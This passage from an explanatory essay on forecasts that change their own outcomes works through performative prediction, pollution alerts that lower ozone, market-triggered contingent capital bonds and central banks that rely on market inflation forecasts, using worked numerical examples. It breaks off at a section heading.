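Perdomo's second result is that forecasts can pass these tests and still be almost useless. In the example, the chance of an event is p + 0.01 if the announced probability p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so every announcement is wrong by one percentage point. A forecaster who chooses at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it can pass any given continuous test, up to a small error. But every forecast is then close to 50%, and the event happens about half the time. The forecasts explain none of the variance, which means they don't help distinguish the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't.

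The expected Brier penalty is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could get in this example. Announcing 0 would make the chance of the event 1%, and announcing 1 would make it 99%. Either would reduce the expected penalty to 0.01, but the forecaster can't discover this from its data. Perdomo shows that forecasts which pass the right tests are "performatively stable", meaning that no rule in a chosen comparison class would have scored better on the outcomes that followed those forecasts. The forecaster's own announcements make the event behave like a fair coin, which it then appears to predict as well as anyone could.

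Perdomo concludes that good predictors should both match outcomes and steer them. The example is a strong argument against judging a forecaster by calibration alone, but a weaker argument for steering. The penalty is equally low when the event almost never happens and when it almost always does. If the event is a disease, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer a healthy population to a sick one.

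Forecasts that pass the tests may also fail to produce a useful prediction set, which is a list of the outcomes that a forecaster considers plausible. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* points out that this can happen even when the probabilities are perfectly multicalibrated. Forecasts near 50% against the rainmaker, for example, leave both "rain" and "dry" on the list.

The road authority can use the same kind of lottery. On its 35-minute days, a forecast below 30 minutes leads to a 35-minute delay, and any other forecast leads to a 23-minute delay. If the authority announces 23 or 35 with equal probability, the average forecast and the average delay are both 29 minutes, but every forecast is wrong by 12. If it announces 29.9 with probability 7/12 and 30 with probability 5/12, the average forecast is 29.94 and the average delay is 30, while the individual forecasts are wrong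 by 5.1 and 7 minutes respectively. In both cases the draw also decides whether drivers get the extra lane that day.

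## The pollution alert that lowers pollution

Air-quality agencies run real schemes that work much like the made-up road authority's. The San Francisco Bay Area's regional air agency, the Bay Area Air District, issues a "Spare the Air" alert when it expects unhealthy air the next day. It issued one on September 8, 2026, because it expected high temperatures inland and light winds (Bay Area Air District, 2026). In such weather, exhaust fumes help to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. According to its *Spare the Air Program FAQs*, the agency asks residents to drive less during an ozone alert and advises people who are sensitive to bad air to spend less time outdoors. If enough people leave their cars at home, the air may stay healthy, which would make the forecast behind the alert wrong.

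According to the Bay Area Air District's *Air Quality Forecast* page for May 30, 2025, the agency alerts the whole region if the forecast for any of five zones is above 100 on the Air Quality Index, a scale from 0 to 500 on which higher numbers mean worse air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides this scale into colour bands, with 100 at the top of the yellow band. For ozone, EPA (2015) set 100 at 70 parts per billion (ppb). The orange band runs from 71 to 85 ppb.

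Suppose an alert lowers ozone by 2 ppb and the agency forecasts in whole numbers. The alert then starts at a forecast of 71, so T = 71 and d = 2, and by the threshold rule no forecast is self-consistent if ozone would reach 71 or 72 without an alert. The agency can't escape by saying only whether ozone will be above 70:

| Ozone without an alert (b) | If the agency says "above 70" | If it says "70 or below" | Accurate report |
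|---|---|---|---|
| 69 ppb | alert, ozone 67 | no alert, ozone 69 | "70 or below" |
| 71 ppb | alert, ozone 69 | no alert, ozone 71 | none |
| 72 ppb | alert, ozone 70 | no alert, ozone 72 | none |
| 74 ppb | alert, ozone 72 | no alert, ozone 74 | "above 70" |

May 30, 2025, may have been such a day. Local News Matters' *First Spare the Air alert of the year due to ozone* (2025) reported the alert, for which the forecast Air Quality Index was 104 in one zone and 101 in another, or about 72 and 71 ppb of ozone. The Bay Area Air District's yearly records show four alerts in 2025 and no days above the federal ozone standard, which is also 70 ppb. The records can't show whether drivers kept ozone below the limit on May 30 or the forecast was simply a little too high.

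### How much an alert lowers ozone

*Voluntary information programs and environmental regulation* (Cutter and Neidell, 2009) compares traffic on days just above the alert threshold with traffic on days just below it. Comparing all days with and without alerts would be misleading, because the agency issues alerts on hot days, when ozone is high anyway. If the threshold is 84 ppb, a day with a forecast of 84 should have almost the same weather as a day with a forecast of 83, but only the first gets an alert. A sudden difference in traffic between such days is therefore probably due to the alert. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the same jump that can make an accurate forecast impossible.

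The study covered 23 alerts between 2001 and 2004. Few days fell exactly at the threshold, so Cutter and Neidell used days within 20 ppb of it, and then within 10 ppb, and adjusted for the forecast and the weather. They also used traffic in Los Angeles as a comparison, because that area published ozone forecasts but did not ask people to drive less. The agency did not publicise the threshold, and Cutter and Neidell had to contact the agency several times before they found an employee who knew it. Drivers are therefore unlikely to have reacted to the threshold itself.

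Alerts reduced daily traffic by 2.5% to 3.5%, or roughly 2,000 vehicles at a typical monitoring point. Much of the reduction came during and just after the morning rush hour. Traffic also fell after 8 p.m., too late to affect that day's ozone much.

The effect on ozone itself is much less certain. The working-paper version of the study estimated reductions in the eight-hour peak of 0.9 to 1.9 ppb, with standard errors of 2.4 to 4.0 ppb. For an estimate of 1.7 ppb with a standard error of 4.0 ppb, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9.5 ppb to a rise of about 6 ppb.

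All 23 alerts came on days when the forecast was within 10 ppb of the threshold. If those forecasts were spread evenly over the 10 ppb and the true reduction was 2 ppb, no forecast could have been accurate for only about five of the alerts, or roughly one a year. But the study doesn't rule out a reduction of 9.5 ppb, which would have made an accurate forecast impossible for nearly all of them.

Sexton (2010), in *Rationing Public Goods by Cooperation or Pecuniary Incentives*, applied the same method to 57 alerts from 2002 to 2009, using data from 1,275 traffic stations. Appeals to drive less reduced car trips by about 2.5%, but the effect almost disappeared when the previous day also had an alert. On the second day of a hot spell, then, car trips hardly drop at the alert threshold, so an ordinary forecast can be accurate.

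### Ordinary errors and other outcomes

Ozone forecasts are often wrong for reasons unrelated to drivers. Neidell (2008), in *Information, Avoidance Behavior, and Health*, studied smog alerts in Southern California from 1989 to 1997. These alerts told people to avoid the bad air rather than to drive less. Around the Los Angeles Zoo, ozone reached the alert level of 200 ppb on fewer than 20% of the 104 days with an alert, and passed it on 35 days without one.

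This kind of uncertainty reduces the smallest possible error but doesn't restore a self-consistent forecast. Suppose ozone can be up to 10 ppb higher or lower than expected, with every value in that range equally likely. If the expected level is 71 ppb without an alert and 69 ppb with one, the chance of exceeding 70 ppb is 55% without an alert and 45% with one. If the agency issues an alert whenever it announces a chance of at least 50%, no probability is self-consistent. But a forecast of 50% is wrong by only 5 percentage points, compared with 50 points against the rainmaker, who controlled the weather completely.

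Whether an alert makes a forecast wrong also depends on what is being forecast. Neidell found that smog alerts reduced attendance at two outdoor attractions by 6% and 13%. Staying indoors protects people's health but doesn't change the ozone level, so an ozone forecast can still be accurate. When Neidell accounted for the information people had received, the estimated effect of ozone on asthma admissions rose by about 160% for children and 40% for elderly people. Noonan (2014) used a similar threshold design in Atlanta and found that elderly people and exercisers tended to cut back on outdoor recreation.

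A forecast of hospital visits could therefore fail much more often than a forecast of ozone. *Significant benefits of pollution alerts for cleaner air and better health* (Dai, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in Toronto in which alerts reduced asthma-related emergency visits by 25%. Suppose a health agency issued a warning whenever it forecast at least 80 visits, and the warning had this effect. The agency could not forecast accurately on any day that would otherwise bring between 80 and 106 visits, because the warning would reduce visits to below 80.

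### Alerts that increase driving

Some alerts seem to have put more cars on the road. On 12 days in Sexton's study, the alert came with free public transport. Free travel increased car trips by 4.5% to 5.6% compared with an appeal alone, leaving traffic about 2% to 3% higher than without an alert. Sexton suggests that regular passengers may have driven to avoid crowded trains.

Tribby, Miller and colleagues examined ten years of traffic around Salt Lake City in *Do air quality alerts reduce traffic?* (2013). Alerts slightly reduced traffic in the centre but caused a larger increase near the edge of the metropolitan area, perhaps because people drove to the mountains to escape the bad air. In another part of Utah, Tiwari, Singleton and Park found 5.1% more car traffic and 12.7% less walking on orange days than on green days (*How does Regional Air Pollution affect Pedestrian, Car, and Transit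 Use?*, 2026). This is weaker evidence about alerts, because the study compared days with very different air instead of days on either side of a threshold. Heavy traffic may also have caused some of the pollution.

If the extra driving raises ozone, the agency has more than one accurate forecast to choose from, rather than none, as with the club that fills up only when people expect it to be full. If ozone would be 69 ppb without an alert and 71 with one, either forecast would come true once announced. The agency's forecasts would be equally accurate whether or not they had made the air unhealthy.

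### Alerts with compulsory measures

Appeals to drive less have small effects, but some governments use alerts to trigger compulsory measures. In northern China, these can include closing factories, stopping construction and restricting traffic. Dai and colleagues studied 57 cities there between 2018 and 2022. They trained models on days without alerts to estimate how polluted the alert days would otherwise have been, and used data from earlier winters to correct for alert days being unusually polluted. They estimated that alerts reduced fine particles (PM2.5) by an average of 44 micrograms per cubic metre, or 38%.

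This estimate depends on how well the models predict severe pollution, but a reduction even half as large would matter to a forecaster. If, for example, the alert threshold is 100 micrograms and an alert always removes 44, no forecast is accurate when the level without an alert would be between 100 and 144. If an alert always removes 38%, the range extends to about 161, because 62% of 161 is just under 100. As with the road authority's extra lane, a more effective remedy widens the range in which no forecast is accurate.

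An alert based on current measurements avoids this problem. Heydon, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Domestic Wood Burning through Voluntary Air Quality Alerts*, describe a trial in Swansea, Wales, that sent people messages when sensors showed high PM2.5 near their homes. Of the 49 participants, 41 said they had avoided lighting a fire at least once because of a message. They were a small group of volunteers, so other households might respond less. Each message reported pollution that was already there, so the participants' reactions could not make it false, but they also could not prevent that pollution.

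### Reporting a range

An agency that has to warn people in advance could give a range instead of a single number. A reported set of values S is self-consistent if every outcome that could follow its announcement lies in S. When S contains only one value f, this is the test R(f) = f.

On the day when ozone would be 72 ppb without an alert and 70 with one, the report "70 to 72 ppb" passes the test. Under the threshold rule, the interval from b − d to b always passes, whether or not it sets off an alert, because b − d and b are the only possible outcomes. A report can pass without being useful, though, since "0 to 500 ppb" would pass every day.

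"Above 70" and "70 or below" are also ranges, and much wider ones, but either would be wrong on this day, as on every day when no single number is accurate. Reporting one of these two categories can even be worse than forecasting a number, because a forecast of 72 is off by only 2 ppb, while "above 70" puts the day in the wrong category.

A colour forecast is self-consistent only if both possible outcomes have the same colour. In the Bay Area example, 70 ppb is yellow and 72 is orange, so neither colour is self-consistent. This always happens when no single number is accurate and alerts start at the edge of a colour band, because the two outcomes are then on opposite sides of the alert threshold and have different colours.

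The threshold and the edge of the band have not always coincided. According to Cutter and Neidell, alerts in 2003 and 2004 started at about 81 ppb, or 92 on the index, while an index value of 100 corresponded to 84 ppb. If an alert lowered pollution by 2 ppb, a day heading for 82 ppb would have ended at 80 with an alert and 82 without one. Both values were in the yellow band, so a forecast of "yellow" would have been accurate either way. But separating the threshold from the edge of the band works only if the alert has a small effect, because a reduction larger than the width of a band would always put the two outcomes in different colours.

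### What the alert rule does with a range

The report "70 to 72 ppb" extends across the alert threshold, so the agency also needs a rule for deciding whether to issue an alert. It could use the top of the range, the middle or the bottom:

| Rule | Result of announcing "70 to 72" | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if the top of the range is above 70 | alert | 70 ppb |
| Alert if the middle of the range is above 70 | alert | 70 ppb |
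| Alert only if the whole range is above 70 | no alert | 72 ppb |

The range is accurate under all three rules, but once the agency has chosen a rule, it knows which end of the range will occur. Alice's set of probabilities had the same problem once someone asked how her boss would treat it. Under the first two rules, the agency has to include values above 70 that it knows won't occur, because a forecast of exactly 70 would not trigger the alert that brings ozone down to 70. Under the third rule, people get no warning on a day when ozone will be 72.

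The range also gives people less information, and the loss is greater when the alert has a larger effect. If ordinary errors can be up to 10 ppb either way, the ozone report has to be "60 to 82 ppb", and only 2 of those 22 ppb are due to the reaction. With the Chinese measures, a day heading for 120 micrograms of PM2.5 might end at 76. Ordinary errors of 10 micrograms would widen the report to "66 to 130", with 44 of the 64 micrograms due to the reaction. A range that wide is little help to someone deciding whether to exercise outdoors.

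The agency can do better by basing the alert on its estimate of b and announcing the ozone level it expects after the alert. On the 72-ppb day, it would issue an alert because ozone would otherwise reach 72 ppb, and it would forecast 70 ppb. This forecast is accurate because the alert no longer depends on it.

The Bay Area agency seems to have done the first half of this already. Cutter and Neidell note that its forecasts did not account for traffic, and so ignored any drop in driving. Its published numbers were therefore closer to estimates of b than to predictions of pollution after an alert. Announcing the lower number might weaken the response, since people who expect healthy air have less reason to leave their cars at home. But if the response weakens gradually as the announced number falls, then by the continuity theorem some forecast will still be accurate after people respond to it.

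## The bank bond that converts when the share price falls

An air-quality agency can base its alerts on its own estimate of how bad the air would be without an alert. Bank regulators are often less sure of their own estimates, and some economists want rescues to depend on share prices instead. A share price works as a forecast because traders base it on what they expect the share to be worth. But if a low price triggers a rescue that raises the shares' value, that price can turn out to be wrong because it triggered the rescue.

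Contingent capital is a bond that can cause this problem. It is an ordinary loan to a bank until some measure of the bank's health falls to a set level, called the trigger. The bond then turns into shares, so the lenders give up their right to repayment and become part-owners. The economist Mark Flannery proposed it in 2005, and it attracted more interest after the 2008 financial crisis. Prescott (2011) explains in *Contingent Capital* that conversion reduces a bank's debts when the bank is weak and would find it hardest to sell new shares. Most early proposals tied the trigger to a market price, usually the bank's share price.

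### A bank with no possible share price

Prescott imagines a bank with one share and a debt of 1. Traders know the bank's total value, V, which its lenders and shareholders divide between them. If the debt remains a debt, the lenders receive 1 and the share is worth V − 1. If the share price is 1.5 or less, the debt turns into half a share. There are then 1.5 shares and no debt, so each share is worth V/1.5. If p is the price, the response function is:

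R(p) = V/1.5 if p ≤ 1.5
R(p) = V − 1 if p > 1.5

Suppose the bank is worth 2.5. Traders who expect conversion will pay 1.67 for a share, but the debt does not convert at that price. Traders who expect no conversion will pay 1.5, and at that price the debt converts, so neither expectation is consistent with the rule.

A price based on conversion is self-consistent only if V/1.5 is at most 1.5, so V must be at most 2.25. A price based on no conversion is self-consistent only if V − 1 is more than 1.5, so V must be more than 2.5. No price is self-consistent when V is above 2.25 but no more than 2.5.

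| Value of the bank (V) | Share value with conversion | Share value without conversion | Self-consistent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| 2.4 | 1.60 | 1.40 | none |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.50 | none |
| 2.6 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

As in the school example, a low forecast brings help that raises the outcome, but here the help comes from the lenders. They give up a debt of 1 for half a share, which is worth 0.75 at the trigger price. The existing shareholder gains the difference of 0.25, which is also the width of the range in which no price is self-consistent.

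Unlike a wrong weather forecast, which can stand until the weather arrives, a wrong price gives people a reason to trade. Suppose the bank is worth 2.4 and the price is 1.5. At that price the debt will convert and make the share worth 1.6, so traders want to buy. Once they push the price above 1.5, the debt will not convert and the share is worth only 1.4, so they want to sell. Economists say such a market has no equilibrium.

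Most proposals would give the lenders more shares, to punish shareholders for letting the bank get into trouble. If the debt converted into a whole share, every bank would have at least one possible price, but banks worth more than 2.5 and up to 3 would have two. Prescott points out that conversion could help shareholders even on terms that look harsh. Shares in a bank that probably can't pay its debts are worth very little, and a small stake in a bank without those debts may be worth more.

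### When there is exactly one price

Sundaresan and Wang (2010), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger*, worked out how to avoid both problems. The condition is simplest on the day the bond falls due. Suppose a bank has n shares and a bond that pays C. If the total value of the existing shares falls to K, the bond converts into m new shares. Each share is worth K/n at the trigger, so the new shares are worth mK/n. There is exactly one price for every possible value of the bank if, and only if,

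mK/n = C.

Each bank value has exactly one self-consistent share price only if bondholders neither gain nor lose by converting at the trigger price. If they lose, there is a range of bank values, of width C − mK/n, with no self-consistent share price. If they gain, some range of bank values has two.

In one of their examples, a bank has one share, owes 90 to other lenders, and has a bond that pays 10 and converts when the share price falls to 5. Suppose the bond converts into one share and the bank's assets are worth 104. If the bond doesn't convert, the existing share is worth 4, which forces conversion. If it does convert, two shares divide the 14 left after the bank pays the other lenders, so each is worth 7, which is too high for conversion. So no share price is consistent with the conversion rule. If the bond converts into two shares instead, there is exactly one consistent price whatever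 the assets are worth.

The right number of shares is harder to set before the bond falls due, because the bond's market value keeps changing. Suppose the same bank's assets are worth 100 today and will eventually be worth 80, 100 or 120, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The bond is worth 5.83 today because it may not pay in full. Two shares would be worth 10 at the trigger price, so converting it into two shares today would give bondholders too much. The share price could then be 6.67 without conversion or 4.17 with it. For only one price to be possible, the bond would have to convert into about 1.17 shares today and a different number tomorrow. Sundaresan and Wang considered it impractical to write a contract that gave the right number for every day and circumstance.

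They also warned that people would try to manipulate the price, since shareholders would gain by keeping it above the trigger and bondholders by pushing it below. They cited a struggle in 1994–95 over contracts that paid out if the price of certain Venezuelan bonds rose to a set level. A fund that owned the contracts bought the bonds to raise their price, while the investment bank that had sold them the contracts tried to keep it down. About 20% of the bonds changed hands at the height of the struggle, and the price rose by 10%.

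Sundaresan and Wang concluded in the published version of *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015) that a bond with a single price could not penalise managers for taking too much risk. In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger* (2019), Pennacchi and Tchistyi found an error in the proof. According to the theorem, the bond's value had to equal the value of the new shares at the trigger price both at conversion and at all times before, but only the condition at conversion is necessary.

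The correction matters because traders can anticipate a conversion. If they trade continuously and the bank's value changes without sudden jumps, the share price can fall gradually to the trigger while the bond's price rises to the value of the shares it will become. No value passes from shareholders to bondholders at the moment of conversion, because the shareholders have already taken the loss. A bond can therefore penalise shareholders and still have a single price. Glasserman and Nouri (2016) reached this conclusion independently in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*.

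The part of the original result about missing prices still holds. If conversion favours shareholders, anticipating it does not solve the problem, because the expected gain keeps the share price above the trigger and so prevents the conversion. As the bond nears maturity, the expected gain shrinks and the price falls below the trigger.

Even the problem of two prices can return if trading stops. Berg and Schliephake (2024), in *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information*, argue that the later papers only partly solved this problem, because those papers assume continuous trading but exchanges may suspend a bank's shares in a crisis. They show that traders can also reach a single outcome if each has a slightly different but fairly accurate private estimate of the bank's value. However, their model covers only bonds whose conversion hurts shareholders, so it does not address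 the case where no consistent price exists.

### A regulator who reads the share price

A regulator could use the share price as evidence without following a fixed trigger. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, studied a regulator who looks at the price and then decides whether to intervene. In their model, traders know how much the bank is worth, but the regulator does not.

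Suppose the regulator wants to intervene if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $5, and intervention adds $2 to their value. If the price is $5.50, the shares may be worth that much without any help, or they may be worth only $3.50 without help and traders expect an intervention to add the other $2.

If the regulator has no other information, no system of prices can work. The proof considers the two possibilities:

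- Suppose two different bank values lead to the same share price. The regulator sees the same price and acts in the same way in both cases, so the shares are still worth different amounts. Traders would therefore not give them the same price.
- Suppose every bank value leads to a different price. The regulator can then work out the value from the price, and will intervene exactly when the shares would be worth less than $5. Shares worth $3.50 will rise to $5.50, the same price as shares worth $5.50 without help. So two values lead to the same price after all.

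With an automatic trigger at $5, the shares would have no price only if they were worth between $3 and $5 without help. The regulator's uncertainty extends this range to $7, because the regulator could mistake shares worth $5.50 for shares worth $3.50.

The regulator can avoid this problem if it has some information of its own. Suppose inspectors can estimate what the shares would be worth without help to within 90 cents. If the price is $5.50 and their estimate is $4, the shares can't be worth $5.50 without help, so they must be worth $3.50. This always works if the inspectors' largest possible error is less than half the effect of intervention, which is $1 in this example. If the error can be larger, there is again no equilibrium. If the largest possible error is just below the limit, there may be several equilibria, and the regulator intervenes too often in some of them.

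A more effective intervention therefore makes the price easier to interpret, because it moves the two possible explanations further apart. The regulator can use this because it has a second source of information. The road authority had none, so a more effective lane only widened the range in which no forecast was accurate. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices cannot replace inspections, and that regulators need fairly good information of their own before they can learn from the market. If the inspectors' estimate is too rough, publishing it or looking at bond prices as well as share prices does not solve the problem.

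These results apply when intervention raises the value of the shares. If it lowers their value, as a forced sale of the bank's assets might, a weaker bank always has a lower share price, and the regulator can infer the bank's condition from the price. But Bond and colleagues cite some evidence that intervention can help investors. A 2001 study by DeYoung and colleagues found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor inspection results.

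If no price exists in theory, Bond and colleagues suggest that trading in a real market would break down, because dealers who expect to lose money at any price will stop offering to buy and sell.

### What traders did in the laboratory

Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested these ideas with 424 students in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to buy and sell an asset whose basic value was a random amount between $2 and $8 in laboratory money. Six traders learned this value, and the other four saw a value 60 cents lower. This difference gave them a reason to trade, but nobody knew which group they were in.

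Conversion was the right decision if the basic value was below $5. In some rounds it added $2 to the asset's value, and in others it took away $2. The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to convert:

- **Fixed trigger.** Conversion was automatic if the median price was below $5.
- **Regulator.** Three other students saw the median price and decided whether to convert, earning $10 in laboratory money for a correct decision. The computer carried out one of their decisions at random.
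- **Prediction market.** The regulators also saw the price of a ticket that would pay $1 if conversion took place.

In rounds without any possibility of conversion, average price errors were only 14 to 28 cents, depending on the asset's value. Decisions about conversion were much less reliable, especially close to $5:

| Who decides | Effect of conversion | Basic value | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
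| Fixed trigger | adds $2 | $4.40 to $4.99 | 58% |
| Fixed trigger | takes away $2 | $5.00 to $5.59 | 67% |
| Regulator | adds $2 | $5.00 to $5.59 | 50% |
| Regulator | takes away $2 | $5.00 to $5.59 | 45% |

The top row falls in the range where, in theory, no price exists. The average price error in that row was about $1.62, compared with 21 cents when conversion was impossible. In the rest of that range, from $3 to $4.39, the error was about $1.04, but only 17% of decisions were wrong.

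*An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital Triggering Mechanisms* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, reported that prices in this range clustered around $5. A trader who expects an asset to be worth $6.70 after conversion wants to buy it at any lower price. But if enough traders bid more than $5, the median price rises above the trigger and there is no conversion.

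The size of the possible errors may explain why traders prevented conversion more often when the basic value was close to $5. If the basic value is $4.70, a price just above $5 prevents conversion and is wrong by about 30 cents, while a price just below $5 is wrong by about $1.70. If the basic value is $3.50, a price just below $5 is wrong by about 50 cents, and a price just above it by about $1.50. In both cases, prices more often ended up on the side of $5 with the smaller error.

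Having a regulator decide did not improve on the fixed trigger and spread the mistakes over a wider range of values. When conversion added $2, the prediction market reduced price errors by 70 to 74 cents for values between $3 and $5, and regulators made fewer mistakes at most values. But the market did not help for values from $5 to $5.59, where regulators had made the most mistakes. Tickets in that range cost 52 cents on average, so regulators could learn almost nothing from the price about whether traders expected a conversion.

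These markets were small, and each trader could buy or sell only one ticket, so a larger prediction market might be more informative. Still, the experiment suggests that people can keep trading when there is no equilibrium. The traders did so at misleading prices, which often prevented a useful conversion.

### Smoothing the reaction

Some proposed remedies change the bond's terms so that crossing the trigger no longer causes a jump. In Prescott's example, the debt could convert into two-thirds of a share instead of half. If the bank is worth 2.5, the share is then worth 1.5 with or without conversion, and every other bank value also has a single share price. This is Sundaresan and Wang's condition, so it is equally hard to maintain when the bond's value changes. These terms also reward shareholders when the bank gets into deeper trouble. If the bank is worth 2, their share is worth 1.2 with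 conversion and 1 without it.

A sliding ratio can avoid that reward by giving the lenders more shares as the price falls. Prescott proposes a formula that starts at two-thirds of a share when the price is 1.5 and rises to seven shares when it is 0.25:

| Value of the bank | Price without conversion | Price with the sliding ratio | Shares for the lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
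| 2.4 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.57 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 7.00 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.15 | 5.67 |

Each bank value has one price, and conversion hurts shareholders unless the bank is worth less than about 1.17. Prescott deliberately chose a conversion formula that always leaves them something. If the formula could wipe them out, a price of zero would be self-consistent for any bank, however healthy, because it would trigger the conversion that made the shares worthless.

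The bond could instead keep its original rate of half a share but convert gradually as the share price falls. Suppose none of the debt converts at a price of 1.6, all of it converts at 1.4, and the proportion changes steadily in between. A bank worth 2.4, which had no possible price before, now has a share price of about 1.51, and about 45% of its debt converts. The amount converted no longer jumps at any price, so the continuity theorem guarantees a price for every value of the bank.

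A lottery could also smooth the reaction. If all the debt converts with a probability that rises from 0 at a price of 1.6 to 1 at 1.4, then a price of 1.5 gives an even chance of conversion. If the bank is worth 2.4, its share will then be worth either 1.6 or 1.4, an average of 1.5, so traders who do not mind risk will accept that price. This lottery determines whether the debt converts, unlike a randomised forecast, which only varies what the forecaster says.

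Smoothing would also help the road authority. Suppose the time it keeps the extra lane open rises from zero when the forecast delay is 25 minutes to the whole rush hour when the forecast is 35. If the reduction in delay is proportional to the time the lane is open, a forecast of about 29.5 minutes comes true on the day that previously had no accurate forecast.

Smoothing may make the reaction too weak. The bank worth 2.4 gets rid of less than half its debt, and the drivers get the extra lane for less than half the rush hour. Also, only the people who control the reaction can smooth it. A forecaster can recommend smoothing, but cannot make a forecast accurate by smoothing while the bank or the road authority keeps its old rule.

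### Triggers that use other information

A trigger could depend on the combined market value of the bank's shares and debt. In Prescott's example, the debt would convert if the total was 2.5 or less. Conversion changes how lenders and shareholders split the bank's value but not the total, so the contradiction disappears.

However, supporters of contingent capital want conversion to make the bank more valuable. A bank with heavy debts may turn down good investments because much of the profit would go to its existing lenders, a problem called debt overhang. If removing the debt adds 0.2 to the bank's value, a bank worth 2.4 without conversion is worth 2.6 with it, and the total again contradicts the trigger. This happens whenever the bank's value without conversion is above 2.3 and no more than 2.5. Bank debt and deposits also trade much less than shares, if they trade at all, so their market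 value is harder to observe.

Another option is to add a market in tickets that pay 1 if the debt converts and nothing otherwise. Prescott's rule converts the debt if the share price is at most 1.5, or if it is at most 1.67 and the tickets cost 1. Banks worth 2.4 and 2.6 can then both have a share price of 1.6. Tickets on the first bank's conversion cost 1, so its debt converts, while tickets on the second's cost nothing and its debt does not.

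Each bank has only one possible outcome under this rule. If traders expected no conversion at the bank worth 2.4, its share price would be 1.4, which would force conversion. If they expected conversion at the bank worth 2.6, its share price would be 1.73, which would prevent it. (The working paper reverses the two ticket prices and divides the bank's value by 2 where it should divide by 1.5, but the rule works once these slips are corrected.)

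In practice, tickets will rarely cost exactly 0 or 1. A rule that required a clear answer could not have used the laboratory tickets that averaged 52 cents. But that experiment does not directly test Prescott's proposal, because it combined the tickets with a regulator rather than an automatic trigger.

According to Sundaresan and Wang, no contingent capital had a market trigger, such as the share price, as of November 2011, and most privately issued bonds used accounting ratios. Lloyds issued notes in 2009 that would convert if its core capital fell to 5% of its risk-adjusted assets. Rabobank's 2010 notes had a trigger of 7%. Credit Suisse's 2011 notes would convert if its capital ratio fell to 7% or if the Swiss regulator decided they should.

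Berg and Schliephake note that bonds with accounting triggers always have a single price, because traders can work out from the bank's accounts whether the bond will convert, and the share price does not affect whether it does. Like the pollution messages in Swansea, an accounting trigger responds to a measurement rather than a forecast.

It may therefore react too late. A 1991 US law required regulators to restrict or close banks whose capital ratios fell too low. Prescott found that failures after the 2008 crisis still cost the deposit insurance fund about 24% of the failed banks' assets, excluding Washington Mutual, on which the fund lost nothing. Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalised on September 25, 2008, the day it failed. A regulator with the power to decide might act faster, but one who relies on the share price will have the same difficulty as the regulator in Bond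 and colleagues' model.

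## The central bank that follows market forecasts of its own policy

A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), tries to keep inflation close to a target, mostly by changing short-term interest rates. Higher rates lower inflation by reducing spending, but this takes many months, so the bank has to act on forecasts. In the 1980s and 1990s, several economists and Fed officials suggested using other people's forecasts, either taken from published surveys or inferred from market prices.

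Traders forecast what inflation will be after the central bank has acted. Suppose the target is 2%, and traders can see that an oil shortage will push inflation to 4% if the bank does nothing. If they are sure the bank will bring inflation back to 2%, they will forecast 2%. A bank that relies on their forecast then sees no reason to act, and inflation reaches 4%. Economists call this the circularity problem. Regulators who use share prices to decide which banks need help have a similar problem, but they choose only whether to step in, while a central bank can change its policy by any amount.

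That freedom makes an accurate forecast possible. Suppose the bank has a 2% target and lowers inflation by as much as the forecast exceeds it. A forecast of 3% then leads the bank to lower inflation by one point, from 4% to 3%. The forecast is self-consistent, but inflation is still one point above the target.

### How the signal shrinks

A small model, made up for illustration, shows what happens if the bank reacts more strongly. Let u be a shock that traders can see and the bank cannot, and let i be the bank's move, measured by how far it lowers inflation. Inflation then misses its target by u − i. Traders forecast a miss of m, and the bank moves by k times that amount, so i = k × m. An accurate forecast has to satisfy m = u − k × m, which gives

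m = u/(1 + k).

The table shows the results for a shock of 2 percentage points. The last column allows for a bank that misreads the forecast by 0.1 points in either direction.

| Strength of reaction (k) | Forecast miss | Bank's move | Largest possible miss with the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.10 |
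| 99 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 9.92 |

For every k there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. As k rises, inflation gets closer to the target, but the bank learns less about the shock from the forecast. To hit the target exactly, the bank would have to offset a 2-point shock in response to a forecast that shows no miss. However large k is, k times zero is zero, so the bank would not change its policy and inflation would miss the target by 2 points.

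Small errors make a strong reaction dangerous long before that limit. If the bank misreads the forecast by e, and traders cannot foresee the mistake, inflation misses its target by u/(1 + k) − k × e. As k grows, the first term shrinks but the second grows. With these numbers, a k of about 3.5 minimizes the largest possible miss, at about 0.8 points.

Real misreadings can be much larger than 0.1 points. A common measure of expected inflation is the yield gap between ordinary government bonds and bonds that compensate investors for inflation. Bernanke (2004), in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, explained that this gap also includes a reward for bearing the risk of inflation. Estimates of the reward ranged from 0.35 to 1 percentage point, and it changed over time. In the spring and summer of 2003, the ten-year gap fell by about 0.4 points and then rose by about 0.8. Bernanke,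 then a Fed governor, doubted that expected inflation had moved that much. If the 0.4-point fall had been a false signal, a bank with a k of 9 would have pushed inflation 3.6 points off course.

### Why the bank always wants to react more

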